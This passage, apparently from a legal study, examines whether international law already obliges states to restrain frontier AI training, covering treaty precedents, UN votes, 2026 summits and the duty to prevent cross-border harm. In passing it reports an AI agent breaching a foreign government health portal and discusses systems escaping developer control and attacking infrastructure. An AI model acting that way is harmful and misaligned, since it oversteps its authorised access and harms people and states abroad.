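Private lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, also failed. Some of the plaintiffs feared it could destroy the Earth. According to Wilson, an American court found only "potential adverse consequences", which was not enough to let the plaintiffs sue. Germany's Constitutional Court considered the theories about miniature black holes unsubstantiated, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request without giving reasons. Wilson criticizes the courts for paying too little attention to the size of the possible harm. These cases are a weak guide to how an international court would treat evidence about AI, because they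 were not between states and the fears behind them had little scientific support.

### How other technologies came under restriction

The International Court of Justice observed in 1996 that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific instruments. States have taken a similar approach to civilian technologies, though many of those instruments are not binding.

| Technology | Binding on the states that joined | Not binding, or not in force |
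|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1925 Geneva Protocol (use in war); 1972 convention (development, production and stockpiling) | Later calls by the parties for better laboratory safety |
| Chemical weapons | 1925 Geneva Protocol (use in war); 1993 convention (development, production, stockpiling and use) | |
| Human cloning | A Council of Europe protocol banning the cloning of human beings | 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning |
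| Geoengineering | 1977 convention against hostile environmental modification | 2010 decision by parties to the biodiversity convention; 2013 amendment on marine geoengineering |

States banned the use of biological weapons in war 47 years before they banned their development. For chemical weapons, the gap was 68 years. Most lawyers now think that customary law also forbids the use of chemical weapons, even by states outside the treaties. But that custom developed around the treaties and drew on decades of revulsion at gas, so it is not an example of a technology becoming illegal without states acting to ban it.

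The Biological Weapons Convention also has limits as a model for AI. As Wilson points out, it prohibits agents only in types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. In 2011 scientists engineered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread among ferrets, and defended the work as preparation for a natural mutation. Such research can comply with the convention even if it risks a catastrophic accident. An AI treaty with the same exception would restrict almost no civilian laboratories, because their developers could truthfully say their purpose was peaceful.

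Governments can share a moral judgment about a technology without agreeing on a treaty to ban it, as happened with human cloning. Hardly any government defended cloning babies. But when the UN tried to negotiate a treaty in the early 2000s, governments disagreed about cloning embryos for research, and the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Council of Europe's protocol is binding, but only on the European states that joined it. Wilson mentions an American physicist, Richard Seed, who threatened to do his cloning in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. AI developers could likewise move their training abroad if only some countries restricted it.

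Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, is probably the closest comparison. It is a civilian technology that its supporters see as a remedy for a serious problem, and one country's use of it could harm the whole world. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments not to allow geoengineering that might affect biodiversity, apart from small-scale research, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. The decision is not legally binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention. A 2013 amendment on geoengineering to a treaty on dumping at sea would bind the states that accept it, but only a handful had done so by 2024, far short of the two thirds it needs to enter into force.

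None of the technologies in the table became unlawful to develop through custom alone. This gives the home state's position limited support, since general duties still apply to a technology while governments argue over a treaty. For example, a country that sprayed particles into the stratosphere and ruined its neighbor's harvest could not defend itself just by pointing out that no geoengineering treaty was in force.

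### Freedom of research

A home state might also argue that international law protects the research. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires its parties to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". It also recognizes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. China and the United Kingdom are parties. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, signed the covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation under Article 15.

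Article 4 of the covenant allows a state to restrict this freedom by law, if the restriction is compatible with the nature of the right and serves only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society. In its 2020 general comment on science, the UN committee that monitors the covenant endorsed precaution where research may cause unacceptable harm, but warned that precaution should not block scientific progress. The comment is influential but not binding. A law requiring safety tests before a large training run would probably meet Article 4's conditions easily, but a permanent ban on a whole field would need a much stronger justification.

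It is also doubtful how far Article 15 protects a company that trains a commercial product, as opposed to the scientists who work there. People hold this freedom mainly against their own government. If another rule required a state to restrain its AI developers, the state could not invoke its researchers' freedom to escape that rule, because Article 4 already allows the state to pass the necessary law.

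## Have states begun to accept a legal limit on AI development?

A limit on AI development could bind a home state even without a treaty if governments had come to accept it as customary law. Customary law has no official text, so a claimant has to prove it from what states do and the reasons they give. By late November 2026, many governments had said that advanced AI needs limits, but their public votes and statements gave little sign that they thought international law already limited its development.

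### Proving a custom

The usual method comes from the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The Commission asks for separate evidence of a general practice and of its acceptance as law (*opinio juris*), because states do many things regularly without believing that the law requires them, such as rolling out a red carpet for a visiting president.

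The Permanent Court relied on this distinction in *Lotus*. France had pointed out that countries rarely prosecuted foreign officers after collisions at sea. The Court replied that this would show a custom only if those countries had held back because they felt a duty to do so. By the same reasoning, a government that restricts AI training to save electricity does not help establish a customary ban.

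State practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. That helps the case for a rule about AI, since frontier systems are recent. In 1969 the International Court of Justice considered whether a rule for dividing the seabed in an eleven-year-old treaty had become custom, which would bind West Germany even though it was not a party to the treaty. The Court said that a short period did not by itself prevent a rule from becoming custom. But it required practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform", including the practice of states whose interests were specially affected, and it found that the rule had not become custom.

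A General Assembly resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but how states vote and explain their votes can be evidence of one. Companies' conduct does not count as state practice. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed pacing frontier AI development. Their views may influence governments but are not evidence of what states accept as law.

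### What the General Assembly has voted for

| Date | Text | Outcome | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote | Stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law |
| July 2024 | Chinese-led resolution on AI capacity | Adopted without a vote | Help developing countries gain access to AI |
| November 2024 | Draft on military AI, in the First Committee | 165 to 2, with 6 abstentions | Study the risks and cooperate voluntarily |
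| August 2025 | Resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Adopted without a vote | Assess AI and discuss its governance |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | None |
| November 2026 | Russian-led draft supporting the panel and the Dialogue, in the Second Committee | 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions | Widen access to AI and prevent its monopolization |

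The March 2024 resolution is the most useful for a claimant. The Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. The United States drafted the resolution, and no state asked for a vote. Part of that call restates existing law, because states must comply with their human rights obligations whatever technology they use. But the resolution is about the use of AI outside the military. It is poor evidence of a limit on development, because a company that is still training a model has not yet used it on anyone.

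States also cooperated that July, when 140 of them backed the Chinese resolution, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). They wanted developing countries to have more access to AI. That aim is compatible with a limit on the most dangerous systems, but it is not evidence that states accept one.

The wording on military AI was even weaker. In the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, states "would be encouraged" to address the risks and would share knowledge with developing countries "on a voluntary basis". This wording suggests that the diplomats did not think they were restating a legal duty.

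In the 117 to 2 vote, states appointed 40 recommended experts to a panel they had agreed to create in August 2025. They were not voting on whether to control AI. The experts serve for three years and publish an annual assessment of existing research. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the US representative objected to a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, recalled that the group had called for "comprehensive international frameworks". Spain's representative said AI required frameworks that no state could build by itself. Both wanted governments to create something new. In the UN's account of the meeting, nobody claimed that states already had a legal duty to restrain AI developers.

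The Russian draft divided states differently. China, India and Brazil voted for it on 24 November 2026, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), while Western governments opposed it. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that the draft opposed the monopolization of AI by a few countries and corporations and excluded military uses. A state could vote for the draft to support wider access without accepting any limit on development, or vote against it out of distrust of Russia despite wanting strict limits. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

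### What governments said in September 2026

Concern about AI is widespread. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised it at the General Assembly's annual gathering in 2026, compared with three in 2017. More than 20 states, most of them European, called for mandatory safeguards in the same month. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, welcomed the leaders' calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building".

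A call to make safeguards mandatory most naturally means that they are not mandatory yet. A government that thought a rule was already in force would have reason to accuse someone of breaking it, as Australia and New Zealand did when they took France to court over nuclear tests. No comparable public protest about the training of a frontier system has come to light. (A complaint about a particular intrusion, such as an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal, is a different matter.)

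President Trump rejected global control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), he said the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there. At a Security Council meeting that week, the American representative opposed global governance of AI development and any shift of responsibility to international organizations, but the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation.

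China's position helps a claimant more, but it still mainly concerns future arrangements. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that the opposing view would help some major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly. He attacked those powers' motives but did not accuse them of breaking the law. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should play a central role in *establishing* a fairer system of AI governance, as Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

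### The White House Accord and the talks with China

The White House Accord is not a treaty, because one side consists of companies. The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in 1952, when Britain argued that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was also a treaty between the two governments. The Court held that the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

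The accord is evidence against *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice, even though the president signed it. The Brussels Times, in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, described it as mainly self-regulation, and NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". A president who calls an accord morally binding when nobody can enforce it in court is not accepting an international duty. The accord may be more useful to a claimant as proof that the United States knew about the risks.

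The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two to negotiate comprehensive rules. One, Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need to make major companies report incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify each other. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), but such practices would not legally bind either state.

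Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. An oral commitment can still bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat about Greenland. But Bessent was on television recounting a conversation, and nothing he said shows that the leaders meant to create a legal obligation.

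The understanding also concerns the use of AI in war. According to Xinhua's broader account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". One remark by one president is not enough to start forming a customary rule, but a rule might begin to form, at least between the two countries, if both governments repeated that as a legal commitment and acted on it.

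### Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments, AI companies and researchers for what he called the Paris Call. The first states to sign were France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Bessent joined the talks, but the United States was not among the first signatories. Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed.

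In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories accept a "collective responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions". They were most likely using "responsibility" in its everyday sense rather than its legal one, because companies also signed the declaration, and they do not owe the duties that international law places on states.

Their promise about cross-border harm bears more directly on state responsibility. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the policymakers undertook to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries. A home state could argue that this shows the law is unsettled, while a claimant could answer that governments can only clarify responsibilities that already exist. On either reading, the promise concerns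 the consequences of harm and does not require anyone to stop a training run.

Barbados and the UN hosted a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The organizers did not intend to adopt a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres does not speak for any state, and the framework he asked for did not yet exist.

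### Rules for products rather than laboratories

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a better source of legal wording than any summit, because its drafters meant to create obligations. But it excludes most of what a claimant would need. The convention does not cover national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A claimant could argue that testing a dangerous system falls within that exception. Parties must also consider whether certain *uses* of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

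The European Union's AI Act is stricter and already law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market must assess and reduce "systemic risks", wherever they are based. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but a developer must notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will meet the Act's threshold. China's 2023 rules on generative AI similarly cover services offered to the public and exempt research that isn't offered to the public.

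Laws like these count as state practice, but they are weak evidence of opinio juris because a legislature can have many reasons for passing a law. The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to harmonize its internal market. If it repealed the Act, the United States could not claim that the EU had broken international law. For the Act to support a customary duty, the EU would have to say that it regulates these models because international law requires it to. Other states would then have to legislate for the same reason.

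Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. That would put real pressure on developers, but it would apply only to selling in a country, and a developer could avoid it by selling elsewhere.

### Does asking for a ban admit that there isn't one?

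Several proposals would prohibit the development of superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition until development has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The next month researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement that would cap the computing power used in training and have governments monitor AI chips.

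In September 2026, more than 70 British members of parliament and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a bill by Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligence, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They also wanted an international agreement to prevent its creation. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Under customary international law, that reply is better evidence of the United Kingdom's position, because individual lawmakers don't speak for the state and the bill has not become law. Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress who wrote in November that Congress must ban superintelligence, likewise doesn't speak for the United States.

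A call for a treaty against superintelligence does not necessarily imply that building it is currently lawful, because states often write treaties about things that are already unlawful. In the first article of the 1948 Genocide Convention, for example, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law, as the General Assembly had affirmed in 1946. It is reasonable to infer that people who demand a superintelligence treaty think building it is lawful now, since otherwise they could ask governments to obey existing law. But someone might also want the treaty to add definitions and inspections to a duty that states already have.

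A treaty can confirm a rule only if the rule already exists. Supporters of the Genocide Convention could point to the 1946 resolution, but no similar text exists on superintelligence. A precise cap on computing power couldn't codify existing custom either, because states have no settled practice of observing one.

Still, the demand for a treaty suggests only that no specific ban exists. Someone can consistently believe that a general duty already requires states to control AI developers and that this duty is too vague to work without a treaty. Governments that ask for mandatory safeguards may believe both, though they have not said so.

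A treaty could also change customary international law later. The International Law Commission accepts that a treaty may give rise to a general practice that states come to accept as law, and the resulting rule can bind states that never joined the treaty. For superintelligence, that would depend heavily on whether the United States and China took part.

### Why the United States and China matter most

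The Commission defines specially affected states as those that are particularly involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For a rule on navigation, these would include coastal states and the states where ships are registered. The Commission adds that the term does not refer to a state's power, so America's wealth and China's army give them no extra weight.

One might object that every country is specially affected by superintelligence. If an AI system escaped human control, Barbados could suffer as much as the United States, and its government has at least as good a claim to a say in the rule. This objection is partly persuasive, and a fair assessment would consider the states exposed to the risk as well as those whose companies create it.

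A customary limit also needs the leading AI states because a practice of restraint has to include states that could do otherwise. Barbados has no company that trains frontier models, so the lack of training there is not evidence of what its government thinks the law allows. The United States and China do have such companies, and both let them continue. China's calls for restrictions would carry more weight if it had stopped its own developers on the ground that international law required it. The Commission says that a state's practice may deserve less weight when its words and conduct differ.

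In the nuclear weapons opinion, the nuclear powers' open reliance on deterrence prevented a customary ban from forming. The United States has opposed limits on AI just as openly. According to VOA, Trump has declared that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

If a customary limit formed anyway, the United States might claim to be a persistent objector, a state that opposed a rule while it was forming and so is not bound by it. Norway succeeded with a similar argument in 1951, when Britain relied on a supposed ten-mile limit for closing off bays. The International Court of Justice found that no such general rule existed, and added that one could not have applied to Norway in any case, because Norway had always opposed it.

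The objection must be clear, known to other states and persistent. If the United States has been objecting to a legal limit on development, its statements so far easily meet the first two conditions. In some of them, however, it objects to the UN's authority instead, and a state can reject UN oversight without denying that it has a duty. To meet the third condition, the United States would have to keep objecting under later presidents. Even then, the exemption would not cover peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart.

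## Does the duty to prevent cross-border harm cover AI development?

The duty to prevent cross-border harm, also called the no-harm rule, is the best candidate for a general duty that restricts AI development without naming it. It requires a state to use due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts, to keep activities under its jurisdiction from significantly harming other states. It applies to private companies' activities as well as the government's own, and the United States once won a case against Canada on this basis. Courts have confirmed the duty several times, so a developer's home state would gain little by denying that it exists. A better argument would be that the duty covers things like smoke and chemicals, not computer programs.

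### A smelter, a minefield and a pulp mill

The case against Canada concerned a private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulfur dioxide drifted south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The two governments agreed in 1935 to arbitrate. According to InforMEA, an online collection of environmental law, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage between 1932 and 1937. Lawyers usually cite the final award, *Trail smelter case* (1941), in the Reports of International Arbitral Awards, for the principle that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada had to ensure that the smelter's conduct complied with Canada's own obligations. The tribunal ordered the smelter to stop causing damage in Washington but let it keep operating under a system of measurements and emission limits.

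The award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had already agreed to pay for earlier damage. *Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)* (1941) also reproduces the arbitration agreement, which required the tribunal to apply American law and practice on similar questions as well as international law.

*Corfu Channel* concerned mines in Albanian waters, not pollution. Two British warships struck the mines in October 1946, and sailors died. The ICJ based Albania's duty to warn partly on every state's obligation not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. That wording could easily cover harm done through software, but it requires the state to know of the acts. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds two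 conditions in the judgment. The state must know of a potential harm to another state's rights from its territory, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing that harm.

The Court inferred that Albania knew about the mines from evidence that included Albania's close watch on the channel. The mines' presence in Albanian waters was not enough on its own to establish this. A government whose own officials test frontier models would likewise find it hard to claim ignorance of the dangers those officials report.

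*Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) arose after Uruguay authorized two European companies to build mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The ICJ traced the duty of prevention to *Corfu Channel* and said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. The state must both adopt rules and vigilantly enforce them against public and private operators. The Court also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant cross-border harm, particularly to a shared resource.

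The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties under its treaty with Argentina by authorizing the mills before informing the joint river commission. By eleven votes to three, it found no breach of Uruguay's substantive duties, because Argentina had not proved that the mill in operation was harming the river or that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence over pollution. The Court refused to order the mill's dismantling.

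### The procedure for dangerous but lawful activities

The fullest account of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), or the Prevention Articles. They are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the work on them, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of them. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. The articles therefore bind a home state only where their content matches customary law, which is more likely for the general duty than for details such as deadlines.

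Article 1 covers activities that international law does not prohibit and that risk significant harm to other states through their physical consequences. If a home state proves that no rule bans AI training, it has therefore shown only that training meets the first of these conditions. A state that neglects its preventive duties can be responsible for that neglect, even though the training itself is still not prohibited. The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. The harm may be to people, property or the environment, and the states do not need to share a border.

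Article 3 requires the home state to take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimize the risk. Later articles set out the steps:

- Under Article 6, the state must require its own authorization before the activity starts, before any major change to it, and for activities already under way.
- Under Article 7, it must base that decision on an assessment of the possible harm to other states.
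- Under Article 8, if the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, it must notify the states likely to be affected, give them the available technical information, and wait up to six months for their response before deciding.
- Under Article 9, it must consult them in good faith if any of them asks. If they cannot agree, it may authorize the activity anyway, but it must take their interests into account.

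The International Law Commission deliberately gave the states at risk no veto. A state that has not been notified can still start the process under Article 11 if it documents reasonable grounds, but a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension" is not enough. During the consultations, the home state must, if asked, arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

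When a private company carries out the activity, the government has to set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it, but does not have to manage the activity itself. This can require the government to change its laws. During the American Civil War, the Confederacy obtained the warship *Alabama* from a British shipyard, and the United States later claimed compensation from Britain. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected in 1872 that this overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. A government today could not excuse itself by saying that it has no statutory power over training runs.

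The other dispute followed a 1986 accident at the Swiss chemical company Sandoz that polluted the Rhine. Switzerland acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. That is probably the closest precedent for a complaint that a government regulates its AI companies too little.

### Is harm done by software physical?

The Commission limited the Prevention Articles to physical consequences to keep the project manageable. It wanted to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, so that a central bank, for instance, would not have to consult neighboring states before raising interest rates. If cheap AI labor put millions of people abroad out of work, that harm would very likely fall outside the Articles too, however severe.

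The commentary also says that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the consequences must flow from that quality. It gives the example of a weapons stockpile, which falls within the Articles because it could explode by accident, not because a government might use the weapons in war.

A home state could use this to argue that the Articles do not cover the main harm feared from superintelligence. A data center has physical effects, such as giving off heat and consuming electricity, but the feared harm comes from what the model does. On this reading, the Articles would cover a chemical leak from the building's cooling system but not a model's attack on a foreign power station.

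A claimant could answer that a computer acts on other machines through electrical signals, and that if a model opened the gates of a foreign dam, the flood would be physical harm. The stockpile example also helps the claimant when a system escapes its developers' control and does damage that nobody ordered, because this is more like an explosion in the warehouse than a government firing its weapons. The comparison to firing weapons fits a person who uses a model to attack another country.

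An earlier draft of the commentary was stricter. In June 2001 the International Law Commission (2001) described a consequence that arises "in response to a natural law" and not from "an intervening policy decision". The final version contains neither phrase. This is weak support for the argument a claimant might make that the Commission had relaxed the test, because the requirement of a physical quality remained and the drafters may have thought the extra words unnecessary. Even the draft would not clearly exclude a system that had escaped control, because the system's behavior would not be anyone's policy decision.

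The home state still has the better reading of the Commission's text, whose examples include reservoirs and chemicals. But the requirement, which the Commission adopted for convenience, limits the scope of the Articles, and the obligation in *Corfu Channel* has no such limit. A court would therefore reject a claim on this ground only if it thought the customary duty went no further than the Articles.

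### Training, release and use

Even if harm through software counts, the home state can argue that training is not the hazardous activity. A stored model harms nobody, so the danger begins when a company releases the model or a customer uses it.

This is largely right for deliberate misuse. If a criminal abroad uses a model to design an attack, the important decision in the home state was to release the model, so release would be the activity that needs authorization. For a model that anyone can download and run, the home state has to act before publication, because the developer cannot recall the copies afterwards.

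The argument is weaker for loss of control. Developers often let a system run programs and use networks during training or testing, so it could do harm before anyone decides to release it. Harm to another country's systems has already occurred, when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. The Prevention Articles also apply to activities at the planning stage, so a government must consider the risk before the model is finished.

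The Commission refused to attach a list of hazardous activities to the Articles because it thought that, apart from a few fields such as nuclear energy, the risk depends mainly on the particular application, the context and the manner of operation. So it makes more sense to ask whether a particular training run is hazardous than whether AI training in general is. A run that is likely to produce a model skilled at hacking, on machines with an open internet connection, may well be hazardous, while one that produces a better photo sorter is not, even if it uses a great deal of computing power.

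An activity can also become hazardous after it begins. The commentary describes a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and adds that new scientific knowledge may reveal an existing weakness. Similarly, a training run might start outside the Articles and come within them when tests show that the model can do something its developers did not expect.

The duty falls primarily on the state where the activity takes place. If an American company trains a model in a Norwegian data center, Norway has to authorize and supervise the run, because territorial jurisdiction prevails over competing claims of jurisdiction. If the company spreads the run across several countries, each of them has to fulfill the duty, and they should act jointly where appropriate.

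### Does the duty extend beyond the environment?

The kind of harm the duty covers is a more serious obstacle for the claimant than the physical test. The Prevention Articles cover harm to people and property, but in its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, in *Pulp Mills*, and in its recent climate opinion, the ICJ described the duty as one to prevent harm to the environment. The 1996 opinion defined the environment broadly, as the living space, quality of life and health of human beings, including generations unborn. A disaster that killed people across whole regions might fit that definition, but the theft of money from foreign bank accounts by a model would not.

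(The power plants that supply a training run are squarely within the environmental duty. A claimant could use this to demand cleaner electricity, but it would not make the model any safer.)

The wording of *Corfu Channel* suggests that states owe a free-standing duty of due diligence. If they do, a claimant could avoid the problem. It would have to show that the home state knowingly allowed acts contrary to the claimant's rights, but the harm could be of any kind. If due diligence is only a standard for judging how well a state performs some other duty, the claimant must first identify that duty.

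The International Law Commission is now studying due diligence, a topic it took up in May 2025, when it appointed Penelope Ridings as Special Rapporteur, the member who prepares the reports (International Law Commission, *Due diligence in international law*, 2026). In *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025), Ridings told European governments' legal advisers that due diligence seemed to exist both as a standard of conduct and as an obligation in its own right. She also asked which rights of other states would trigger such an obligation, but did not offer an answer.

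Her first report, A/CN.4/792, followed in March 2026. In it, she reviewed material from the late nineteenth century onward and acknowledged that the legal character of due diligence was unclear. In a lecture the month before, *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, Ridings (2026) had noted that the ICJ did not expressly say in its climate opinion whether a broader obligation covers non-environmental harms.

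Members of the Commission debated the report in July. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (Oyarzábal, 2026) suggests that the no-harm rule could be the broad foundation. The duty of prevention would be its environmental version, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement of impact assessment, and due diligence would be the standard for judging compliance. Oyarzábal noted that several states had argued in the climate proceedings that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm, but he warned against treating environmental law as a template for everything else. He also mentioned that a study group of the International Law Association, a scholarly body, had ended its work on due diligence because it lacked a workable method. Like Ridings, he thought it too early to decide whether due diligence is an obligation in its own right.

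Oyarzábal's scheme would help a claimant in an AI case, because its foundation is not limited to the environment. But it is one member's suggestion, and the Commission is far from adopting a text. Many governments already repeat the *Corfu Channel* wording when they discuss cyberattacks, though they disagree about whether it binds them in that context. A claimant can cite that 1949 judgment and some state practice for a general duty, but the home state can reply that no court has applied such a duty to anything like training a model.

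### What the climate opinion adds

In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires of states on climate change. The Court replied on 23 July 2025, and its reply appears in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). Advisory opinions are not binding, but courts and governments take them seriously. This one is useful for the question of AI because private companies produce most greenhouse gas emissions, just as they build most frontier systems.

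The Court held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate system, even though the harm comes from countless sources. The duty requires due diligence, a standard the Court called stringent. A state must take appropriate measures in light of the available science, relevant international rules and its own capabilities. The Court also discussed precaution, risk assessment, notification and consultation.

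The Court then explained that emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself, but failing to take appropriate measures against foreseeable harm can be, according to IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations*. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) quotes the Court's examples, which include "the granting of fossil fuel exploration licences or the provision of fossil fuel subsidies". A state may also be responsible if it does not take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit private companies' emissions.

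This reasoning avoids the problem of attribution. The Court looked at what the legislature, the regulator and the licensing office had done or failed to do, and did not treat an oil company's emissions as the state's conduct. *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States’ climate-related obligations*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that the Court also endorsed an earlier opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held that due diligence matters most where private persons carry out most of the activity.

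The opinion is less specific than campaigners sometimes suggest. The Court said that a license or subsidy *may* be part of a wrongful act, but it did not say that every new oil field is one. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), the Court made no finding about any individual state and left responsibility to be assessed case by case. CWRRR's *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty for All Countries* adds that the Court did not spell out states' obligations in detail. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in its own climate opinion and called for closer supervision of companies, particularly fossil fuel producers.

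Applied to AI, the argument would be that a home state acts wrongfully if it lets companies train large models and does not take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm abroad, although the training is not wrongful in itself. A permit for a frontier training data center would correspond to the exploration license, and a tax break for the data center would correspond to the fossil fuel subsidy. A claimant could cite the tax break, which is the government's own act, as evidence that the government was encouraging a risk it should have been controlling.

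### Where the comparison with emissions fails

The Court could rely on settled science. It treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science on the causes and consequences of climate change, and governments themselves approve the summaries of those reports. The UN's scientific panel on AI is new, and researchers still disagree about whether a superintelligent system would escape control. The Prevention Articles ask what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known about the risk. That is much easier to answer for carbon dioxide. (How a court should treat a risk that experts dispute is a separate problem.)

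The Court also used the climate treaties to work out what diligence requires in practice. It said that a state that complies with them has probably met most of its customary duty, while a state outside them has to show that its policies satisfy that duty. No AI treaty in force sets a comparable benchmark. This makes it harder for a claimant to show that the home state has done too little, but the home state also cannot defend itself by pointing to a target it has met.

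Emissions are measurable as well. Some governments had argued that nobody could determine each state's share of the problem. The Court rejected this, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, because scientists can establish each state's total contribution, historical and current. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used in training. It is also measurable, but it is a poor guide to harm because two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, while a ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from.

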